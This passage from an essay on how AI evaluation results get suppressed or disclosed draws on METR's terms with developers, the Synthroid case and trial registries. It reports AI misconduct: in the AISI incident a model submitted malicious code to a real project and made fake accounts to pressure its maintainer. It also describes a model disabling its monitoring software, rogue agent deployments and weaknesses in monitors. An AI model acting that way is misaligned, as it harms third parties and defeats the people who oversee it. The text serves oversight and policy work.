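A company can get a similar effect without a formal ban. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses, and preferred to publicize good news. It also reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left over this. Unemployment forecasts are not strictly safety findings, but the case gives a rare view of how a frontier developer handles unwelcome research by its own staff.

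One of those who left was Tom Cunningham, who departed in September 2025 and now works at METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that he told colleagues in a farewell message of a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". The wider claim that OpenAI avoids publishing negative results comes from anonymous sources who spoke to WIRED.

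OpenAI denies it. Its spokesman Rob Friedlander said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team's rigorous analysis covers disruption as well as benefits. The expansion doesn't rebut the charge, because a bigger team can publish more papers and still leave out the awkward ones, as Philip Morris did.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham's criticism in an internal message that WIRED saw. He did not think the company should avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that OpenAI is "not just a research institution", since it also puts the technology into the world, so it must take responsibility for the outcomes. It is unclear from the message alone whether he meant that OpenAI should work on solutions to the problems its economists find, or that the economists should think about the company's position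 before they publish.

The reporting line gives some reason to worry that the second reading is correct. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is best known for damage control in politics and business. NASA had a comparable arrangement when political appointees in its press office decided which climate results to promote. Such a reporting line would make interference easy, but it doesn't show that any took place.

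The best evidence from a named source is older. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, left in October 2024 and explained why in a public post. He wrote that the company had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. This supports the claim that OpenAI reviews publications heavily, but it doesn't show that OpenAI reviews bad news more strictly than good news.

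Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo mentions a particular study that OpenAI blocked, which is a bigger gap in the allegation. The Philip Morris case involved a specific paper, a journal that had accepted it and a date of withdrawal. The alleged pressure at OpenAI comes much earlier and affects which questions the team pursues and which drafts pass internal review. An economist who expects a study of job losses to be held up may never start it. Such pressure could be strong and leave almost no evidence, but a few disappointed employees could also describe ordinary editing in the same terms.

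Gloomy research is not always disinterested either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much office work, and the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. Whether or not that accusation is fair, a company can have reasons to exaggerate a danger as well as to play it down.

### The British institute and its access to models

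Official testers sometimes publish results that embarrass both a developer and themselves. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October and reported that no harm had resulted.

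The institute also replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. The finding is uncomfortable for Anthropic, as the incident was for the institute, whose test had affected somebody else's project.

This case shows that a government tester can describe a serious failure of a named model, including the tester's own part in it, within about three months. A general fear that such models are dangerous did not require the tester to withhold the account. But this is only one case, and outsiders might notice an attack on a real project, which makes it harder to hide than a bad test score. It doesn't prove that the British institute publishes everything it should.

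But the institute can only report on models it can test, and the most capable ones mostly belong to American companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes the story to Politico, which cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. The stated purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

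A short security review before sharing an unreleased model abroad could be sensible, but the report gives no time limit. If the review runs past a model's launch, the British results will come too late to inform the launch, even without censorship. The request also weakens one of the main advantages of having testers in two countries. CAISSI's silence would matter less if another government could test the same models on its own schedule and publish what it found.

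## Contracts that decide who may publish

A developer can write its wishes into a contract, whereas the White House had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their models back from British testers. An outside evaluator normally signs an agreement before it sees an unreleased model, so the two sides settle who may publish the results before there are any.

In principle, the best time to negotiate publication terms is before the research begins, because nobody knows yet whom the terms will favour. But researchers are also least likely to read the terms carefully then, since they want access and often expect good results.

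### What each clause does

Tern, the invented evaluator from earlier, watched Marlow's model switch off its monitoring software in 11 of 40 attempts. Whether anyone else learns of this depends on a few clauses in Tern's contract.

The first is ownership of data. If Marlow owns everything the test produces, it owns Tern's logs and, arguably, the figure of 11 in 40. Tern is safer if it owns its logs and results, while Marlow keeps what it brought, such as the model and its documentation.

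A prior-review clause lets Marlow read the draft before publication. This helps catch mistakes, but the review needs a time limit. The University of California used to allow research sponsors at most 30 days to comment, plus 60 if there was a patent application to file, according to Drummond Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*. After that, the researchers can publish whether or not the sponsor has replied. Under a consent clause, they need the sponsor's permission, so the sponsor can block publication by not answering.

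A narrow redaction clause lists the kinds of information Marlow may remove, and lets Tern tell readers that material was removed and whether Tern's conclusions depended on it. Under a broad clause, Marlow can remove anything it regards as confidential.

Confidentiality clauses are easy to overlook because nearly every contract has one, but a broad definition of "confidential information" can block publication. If the term covers everything Tern learns during the project, it includes the findings, and Tern has promised not to publish them even if another clause encourages publication. A careful draft exempts the evaluator's own findings and sets an end date for the secrecy. Victor DeNoble's agreement with Philip Morris had no end date.

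Termination clauses set out what happens when one party ends the contract early. If Marlow can cancel on the second afternoon and make Tern delete its data, Marlow can block publication without a veto. Tern would want the right to keep its findings so far, publish them and say that the project ended early.

Finally, one party to the contract has editorial control. If that isn't Tern, it might be able to publish the "11 of 40" figure but have to add that the monitoring is adequate.

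A confidentiality clause that covers every result can block publication even if the contract limits review to thirty days and gives the researchers full editorial control.

### The Synthroid study

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid gland produces too little. It came to dominate a market worth $600 million a year, helped by its manufacturer's claim that rival preparations were not bioequivalent, meaning the body did not absorb them to the same extent and at the same rate. In 1987 the manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, approached Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), about testing this claim. Dong had published a letter the year before favouring Synthroid and one other brand, and both sides expected the study to show that Synthroid was better.

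Dong signed the contract in May 1988. It set out the design and statistical analysis in detail and provided that data from the study "is not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. The university prohibited clauses like this, but Dong assumed it was routine. UCSF's committee on human research had approved the study by February 1988, according to a letter from the consumer group Public Citizen, but until 1993 the university did not generally require a central office to review such contracts.

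Boots Pharmaceuticals then took over Flint. Its representatives visited about three times a year to check the work and raised only small problems. By the end of 1990 Dong had the main result, that Synthroid and the three other preparations were bioequivalent, and sent it to Boots.

Boots spent the next four years attacking the study. It objected to the choice of patients, the laboratory tests and the statistics, although it had agreed to the statistical methods in advance. It complained to the chancellor, all the vice chancellors and several heads of department. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems, and one department chairman described the company's conduct as harassment. The university asked Boots for specific allegations of unethical research that it could formally investigate, but Boots did not reply.

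Dong and six colleagues sent their paper to *JAMA* in April 1994, with a covering letter about the sponsor's hostility. Five reviewers read it, the journal accepted it in November, and the editors scheduled it for 25 January 1995. University lawyers had earlier reassured Dong that such clauses had never stopped a publication. But a new university lawyer advised her to withdraw the paper because the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued, and she did so on 13 January.

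Boots was up for sale at the time, and Synthroid was its most important drug. The chemical company BASF bought Boots's pharmaceutical business for $1.4 billion in March 1995 and merged it into a subsidiary, Knoll. That summer, Boots/Knoll employees published their own 16-page analysis of Dong's data in a journal where the lead author was an associate editor. They did not acknowledge the people who had collected the data. They listed 18 "major study limitations" and reached the opposite conclusion.

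*The Wall Street Journal* reported the story in April 1996. In November the FDA told Knoll that it had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid and that it had not disclosed Dong's results. Later that month Knoll agreed to stop blocking the paper. *JAMA* published it on 16 April 1997 with its content unchanged, alongside an apology from Knoll. Dong's team estimated that switching to cheaper preparations could save $356 million a year. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), this assumed that only half of all prescriptions would be for the generic form.

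Knoll never accepted the conclusion. Its president told the *Journal* that he had stopped "a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". Rennie, who was a deputy editor of *JAMA* and not a neutral party, conceded that the study was imperfect. Average levels of one important hormone were similar across the preparations, but individual patients' levels differed, which might matter to someone switching brands. This was a good reason to publish a critical letter next to the paper, but it didn't justify keeping the paper from doctors who could have judged the objection for themselves.

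The consent clause accounts for only part of the delay. The paper was ready to print in January 1995 but came out 27 months later. Answering complaints took up most of the four years before January 1995, and a 30-day limit on review would have cut that short.

Nobody tested the clause in court. One of UCSF's lawyers thought it conflicted with the university's rules and with the purpose of the rest of the contract. UCSF could have asked a judge to rule on this before anyone published, but the seven researchers feared a long court battle and having to defend themselves alone afterwards, so the clause stopped the paper even though it may not have been valid.

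The delay may also have reduced the study's effect. Four months after publication, UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (1997), quoted a critic of the study who claimed that Synthroid sales had not changed, though the newspaper cautioned that it might be too early to tell.

### How common such clauses were

The Synthroid case was extreme, but its publication clause was not unusual. Rennie cites a Carnegie Mellon University study of agreements at research centres run jointly by universities and industry. Sponsors could delete information from publications under 35% of the agreements, delay publication under 53%, and do both under 30%, so about 58% gave the sponsor at least one of these powers.

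Sponsors seem to have used such powers much less often than they held them. In a survey of 2,100 life scientists that *JAMA* printed in the same issue as Dong's paper, 410 had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of these, 28%, or about 5% of everyone surveyed, had done so to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey didn't establish whether the scientists or their sponsors wanted the delay, and a question about delays could easily miss results that never came out. Still, if most restrictive clauses go unused, it is easy to see why a researcher would sign one and why the university's lawyers were so relaxed about Dong's.

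Breaking such an agreement takes some courage. Nancy Olivieri, a doctor running trials of a drug that removes excess iron from the body, had signed a confidentiality agreement with its manufacturer. She came to believe the drug was losing its effect and might be endangering patients, so she reported her results at a conference in 1996, although the company tried to stop her. When Rennie asked her about it, her lawyer advised her not to talk, and she declined.

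Nobody can yet make a similar count for AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### METR's terms with four developers

METR is unusual in describing its terms publicly. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

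METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. No company had a right to approve that report, but METR sent them all a draft as notice a week before publication and made small changes for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit certain evaluation reports for the developer's approval.

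The redaction terms were weaker. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that this judgement was subjective, that it had a fairly high bar for objecting, and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the conclusions are METR's own, but they can't tell how much evidence is missing.

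The option to leave silently is a bigger problem, because a company could read its private report before deciding whether to stay.

Suppose ten developers join an assessment like this one. Monitoring fails at four of them and works at the other six, and the evaluator judges all ten correctly. After reading their private reports, two of the four failing developers leave. The public report then covers eight developers, two of which (25%) have failing monitoring, when the true figure for all ten is 40%. Every sentence in the report could be accurate, and readers would still underestimate how often monitoring fails.

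| What happens | Developers in the public report | What a reader would conclude about the share failing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 10, of which 4 fail | 40% |
| Two failing developers leave silently | 8, of which 2 fail | 25% |
| The same two leave and the evaluator announces it | 8, of which 2 fail, plus 2 unknown | Between 20% and 40% |
| Silent exit is not on offer, so the four failing developers never join | 6, of which none fail | 0% |

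Announcing that developers have left gives readers a range that includes the truth. It also discourages developers from leaving, because people will guess why they left.

But the last row is a serious argument for silent exit, which METR offered partly to protect its working relationships with companies. If companies with something to hide would otherwise stay away, an assessment that two of the four leave is better than one that none of them join. The strength of this argument depends largely on how well companies know their own weaknesses. A company that expects a bad result will avoid an assessment it cannot quietly leave, but one that learns of its problems from the private report can use silent exit to keep them from being published.

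One possible compromise is to let companies withdraw silently before the private reports go out, but only publicly afterward. They could withdraw silently if the work became too burdensome or the security arrangements worried them, but not because they disliked the result.

Four companies took part, according to the report. With silent exit, the list would look the same if a fifth had started and left.

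### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic makes the argument in these reports and METR criticises it, so the redactions that matter most are often in the reports themselves.

For the first review, METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review were revised several times as a result. This kind of access had become routine by the time of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR lists this material and tries to mark each place where non-public evidence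 influenced a conclusion.

When METR judges a redaction, it considers the company's reason for it, whether removing the passage seems appropriate on balance, and whether METR's own conclusions depend on what is missing. The last test is the most useful to a reader, but a passage that makes no difference to METR's verdict can still be the one another scientist would need in order to disagree with it. Cotra argues that outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. She adds that publishing the evidence makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

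The October 2026 review shows what the unredacted text can add. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report had no way of knowing that it made them too optimistic about the monitoring. The review corrects that impression, but readers have to take the correction on trust because they still can't see the examples.

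Anthropic could have vetoed that review. The terms changed on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

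The next results came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

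Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, over which it had a veto, but removed most of the best evidence from the November one, where it had only a right to redact. The most likely explanation is that the October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team saw a great deal of other private data, so Anthropic had more to protect. Better access can make an evaluator's conclusions more reliable but also harder for anyone else to check.

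Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast might accept this as a safety reason, but a company would want to keep such information from its competitors anyway. METR could read the redacted material and form a view about which motive fits. The public can't, so the reason only partly meets the test that others can check it.

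The redactions did not protect Anthropic from criticism. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher overall figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its accompanying review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company with editorial control would probably have preferred to leave that out.

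### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, want arrangements like METR's at Anthropic to become normal practice. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with roughly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. If the developer refuses a request for information, it must give the evaluator a specific reason.

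Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure: the public learns nothing about the assessment, learns only that it took place, gets a summary, or gets a detailed report. Silent exit leaves a company at the lowest level, and even just confirming that an assessment took place would be a big improvement.

They recommend the highest level, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Each report would explain the scope, findings, evidence and uncertainties, and list any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would see the report first and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but it couldn't remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would tell readers if a redaction was material to the conclusions.

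If Tern publishes on a fixed quarterly schedule, people will notice when a report is missing, and Marlow will have to explain why. Nobody would notice a few months without one if Tern published only when it had something to report.

The developer would also publish a response setting out which recommendations it intends to adopt and how. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to a government agency. They could do this while lawyers were still arguing over what to publish.

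Two small early trials are encouraging because their unflattering findings reached the public. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI for three weeks and got similar results, which METR published in October, according to METR's *Updates*. Working inside a company does not guarantee access, though. When METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI's escaped models that summer, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

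### Dependence on the next invitation

The main weakness of all these arrangements is that the developer can end them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR as an organisation to step aside because of conflicts of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

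This description is too harsh on METR's output. The October reviewers called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which an evaluator that was merely flattering its host would not have done. But the description is fair to METR's position. Anthropic tolerated that criticism, and nothing in the published terms obliges it to keep doing so.

More money would help only a little. METR already operates without developers' money, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026, so it can survive losing a partner. But it can get access to an unreleased Anthropic model only from Anthropic.

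Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping around for favourable auditors. If every evaluator insisted on the same 30-day review and the same narrow redaction clause, Marlow would gain nothing by dropping Tern for a more obliging rival. A young researcher in Dong's position would not have to spot the dangerous sentence alone. But standard terms bind only those who use them, and one evaluator willing to accept a veto can undercut the rest. The terms would work better if customers, insurers or governments disregarded assessments done on other terms. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, so that evaluators are less tempted to please a future employer.

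A legal safe harbour is a promise that evaluators who follow certain rules will not face lawsuits or similar retaliation for good-faith safety work. A developer can make the promise in its own terms, or a legislature can put it into law. Brundage and colleagues favour targeted versions that protect only auditors who comply with established best practices, to avoid a liability gap. If an auditor with complete immunity carelessly published a working attack, the victims might have nobody to sue.

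A safe harbour that overrode the consent clause would have worked well in the Synthroid case. Dong's team had a finished paper and a willing journal, and lacked only protection from a claim for damages. A safe harbour would help Tern less, because Marlow doesn't need to sue and can simply not hire Tern again.

Compulsory audits deal with that more directly, since Marlow could no longer respond to a harsh report by doing without an evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. But under the law the developer hires the auditor, so it may be able to replace a strict one with a lenient one the following year. Tern would be less exposed if an independent body assigned auditors to developers and paid the auditors from a common fund, because its access would no longer depend on Marlow's goodwill.

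## Registering a study before its result is known

Even a contract that gives Tern the right to publish is of limited use if the public doesn't know there is anything to publish. Registration means publicly posting a dated description of a planned study and its methods before anyone knows the result. Marlow may still be able to block the report, but if Tern posts an entry in January with a due date of June, a journalist can ask in July where the report is.

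### What outsiders infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out what happens when a seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it to buyers at no cost. Their argument carries over to safety scores. Suppose every developer has a score between 0 (dangerous) and 1 (safe), and everyone knows this. A developer with 0.9 will publish. Outsiders then assume that the silent developers have lower scores on average. That average understates the score of the best silent developer, so that developer publishes too, which lowers the average for the rest. The next best has the same reason to publish, and so on down to the developer with a score of 0, which has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling, and by the end of it outsiders treat silence as a score of 0.

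Companies often stay silent, and *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers one explanation. When a manager keeps quiet about something like an earnings forecast, outsiders often can't tell whether the manager has any information to disclose. In the same way, a silent developer may have a terrible score or may never have run the test, and a developer that never ran it can't prove that it didn't. Developers with bad scores can therefore hide among those with no score.

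Suppose, for example, that a developer has a score with probability p, and that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Developers without a score must stay silent, and those with one publish it only if it is above some threshold t. Outsiders estimate every silent developer's score as the average for the silent group, counting untested developers as 0.5.

A developer whose score is exactly t should not care whether it publishes, so t has to equal that average:

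t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Untested developers are a share 1 − p of the total, and their average score is ½. Developers hiding a score are a share pt, and their average is t/2. Setting t equal to the average score of the two groups combined gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, whose solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p. The share of all developers that stay silent is also s.

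| Probability that a developer has a score | Share of existing scores that developers hide | Share of developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | None are silent |

When only half of developers have a score, most of those who don't publish one have nothing to hide, so outsiders would be wrong to accuse any particular developer of hiding a score. When 99% have a score, nine in ten of those who don't publish one are hiding it. Outsiders then estimate a silent developer's score at 0.09, so only developers with scores below that gain from hiding them.

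Registration works by making outsiders more confident that a particular study has produced a result. Once the completion date in the entry has passed, they can be fairly sure that a result exists, though not certain, because researchers sometimes abandon studies. A good registry therefore also requires the owner to announce a cancellation and give a reason.

The example assumes that outsiders know p and the spread of scores, pay attention, and draw the right conclusion from silence. It also assumes that publishing has no drawback apart from revealing a bad score, that nobody can fake a score, and that developers care only about looking safe. Some of these assumptions are doubtful for AI. A busy legislator may never notice that a report is missing. Publication can also help attackers or competitors, so a silent developer has an innocent excuse.

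The least realistic assumption is that p is fixed. A developer can choose not to run a test, and it has more reason to skip one when a registry makes bad results harder to hide. So the 41% is not a forecast of how many AI findings developers hide. But the example explains why it was so convenient for the US government that no outsider knew which models CAISSI had tested after the pause in June 2026.

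### How medicine registers trials

Medicine has by far the most experience with registration. The US government launched its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and by July 2024 it listed more than 500,000 studies. The law does not require most of them to be registered, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires registration for certain trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices. It exempts the earliest drug trials, small feasibility studies of devices, observational studies and research on tobacco products.

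Each trial under the law has one responsible party, usually the sponsor. That party has to register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. The entry describes the trial and names its outcomes. The primary outcome is the main measure researchers will use to decide whether the treatment works, such as deaths within five years. Sponsors can edit the entry later, but the registry keeps the old versions, so anyone can see if a sponsor has changed the primary outcome, for example from deaths to hospital visits.

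The sponsor normally has to post results within a year of the primary completion date, when the researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. It must report the primary and secondary outcomes and any harm to patients. The results go on the registry itself, so a sponsor can't blame a journal's rejection for leaving them unpublished.

If nothing appears, the FDA can send a private warning called a pre-notice, review the file, and then issue a public notice of noncompliance. The law allows a fine of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day if the sponsor still hasn't complied after 30 days, according to *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. The government can also withhold federal grants, seek a court order, or prosecute.

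Some journals offer a stricter arrangement called a registered report. Researchers send the journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes while there is still time to make them. If they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. After the study, the reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that their conclusions fit the data.

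Accepting a study before its result is known removes editors' temptation to reject a dull result and authors' temptation to make it more exciting. It does much less to stop an employer or sponsor from suppressing the result. *JAMA* had already accepted Betty Dong's thyroid paper when the threat of a lawsuit made her withdraw it, and an earlier acceptance would not have changed her contract. It would have made the withdrawal more obvious, especially at a journal that publishes a notice when authors withdraw. Reviewing a plan can also take months, and an evaluator may get access to a model only three weeks before launch.

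### Evidence from antidepressants and heart disease

Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States have to tell the FDA about their trials in advance, so the agency's files list the trials before anyone knows which results will be unwelcome. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) used these files to find out what had happened to 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical literature for matching papers.

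The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, three were published with a conclusion that matched the FDA's, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were not published. A doctor who read every published paper would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

This roughly fits Dye's argument, since doctors had no easy way of knowing which trials existed. Companies may not have buried all 22 missing trials, because journals may have rejected some and some authors may not have bothered to write theirs up. But the FDA knew about all these trials and that did little for the doctors prescribing the drugs, so a confidential list is not enough. A government that receives AI test results in confidence could leave customers and other scientists in the same position.

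Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials had been published with conclusions that matched the FDA's. So had 7 of the 15 negative trials, much better than the 3 out of 36 in the earlier comparison, but the other 8 were still unpublished or misleadingly reported. The newer trials took place after registration had become common, so registration may explain some of the improvement, but 30 trials is a small sample and other pressures on drug companies had also grown.

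Registration can also stop researchers from changing what counts as success. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this effect in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported all of them between 1970 and 2012. A significant benefit on the primary outcome was found in 17 of 30 trials (57%) before 2000 and 2 of 25 (8%) after.

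One explanation is that researchers used to look at all their measurements and then emphasise whichever had come out well, which they could no longer do once they had to name the primary outcome in advance. DuPont similarly chose the more permissive definition of normal liver enzymes after seeing its workers' results. Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations, including a fall in industry sponsorship and more frequent comparison with existing drugs instead of placebos, and found that registration had the strongest association with the change. Failure to publish doesn't explain the change, since 88% of the trials were published.

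But this study only compares results before and after a single turning point. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the same decades, which left new drugs less room to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. The study is suggestive evidence that specifying outcomes in advance makes reported results less favorable. It provides little evidence about whether registration gets buried results published.

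### Missed deadlines and missing fines

A registry also needs people to post their results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them and late for another 23%. The rest had no results, and the on-time rate had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues thought this was probably because regulators weren't enforcing the law.

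More recent figures are somewhat better. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials that very probably fell under the law had no results on the registry. An independent tracker put the missing share at 21.5%, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, an article by the campaign group TranspariMED. Neither figure is strictly comparable with the 36% from 2019, because they cover different selections of trials and sponsors of older trials have had years to catch up.

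The gap between the two recent estimates points to a flaw in the law. TranspariMED explains that the FDA often has to search a trial's files to find out whether the law applies to it. This makes enforcement slow and expensive, and gives sponsors room to dispute whether a trial is covered. An AI registry would work better with a rule that an outsider could apply in a minute, such as "every test mentioned in a system card".

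The FDA has hardly used its powers. McDermott reports that between 2013 and the spring of 2026 it sent 232 pre-notices, followed up with eight public notices and fined nobody. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices still listed eight recipients and no fines. Six of the eight had a response letter on file, so a public notice seems to get a reply. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters that October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

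Fines are scarce partly because the FDA chooses not to impose them. When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA, the agency agreed to make its pre-notices public but declined to impose penalties, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. TranspariMED, which had suggested the emails, expects hundreds of results to appear because of them. Christopher Morten, who led the petition, worried that the emails might be "more symbolic than substantive", and another critic wanted immediate fines.

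When the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced the campaign, he said that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". A missing result does not prove suppression. TranspariMED thinks deliberate concealment is less of a problem in universities, where writing up a failed treatment does little for a researcher's career. A reporting deadline addresses both forgotten and hidden results.

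Most sponsors eventually report their results, although none has ever paid a fine. A public deadline therefore seems to have some effect even without fines. But the sponsors most willing to ignore it probably include those with the most to hide, and only a credible penalty is likely to make them report.

### A registry entry for an AI evaluation

AI has no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov, but several groups have proposed parts of one. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell et al., 2026) sets out the most developed proposal, a protocol for evaluations. Two of its ten authors are staff of the European Commission's AI Office. Under the protocol, an evaluator sets the evaluation's goals, designs it, and publishes a written plan before running anything. The evaluator can change the plan later but has to document and justify the change.

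Carro and colleagues point out that recent system cards from the largest developers contain very little about why the developers chose the tests they reported, or whether they ran others. Readers are therefore in the position Dye described, where they see good scores but can't tell how many are missing.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for documenting AI evaluations, includes a field for whether an evaluation's developers published a verifiable plan beforehand. Almost no developers seem to have done so. According to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for a registration tool, the template's creators looked at 635 benchmarks and found the field filled in for none of them. The pitch's author has an interest in showing that the tool is needed, and the field covers a benchmark's design, not how a company later used it on a particular model.

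*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a useful starting point for deciding what an entry should contain. It is a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological dangers, including what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the result affected decisions. It was written in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers would apply it to reports written after testing, but evaluators could decide many of the same details in advance.

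The table drafts an entry for Tern's test of Marlow's model.

| Field | Tern's entry | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party and funders | Tern, with money from a foundation and a government agency | Passing the blame when no report appears |
| Question | Can the model switch off the software that monitors it? | Answering an easier question |
| Model version | Exact build number, with safeguards on | Substituting a weaker or safer model |
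| Access | Queries and the model's written reasoning, but not its internal parameters | Overstating how thorough the test was |
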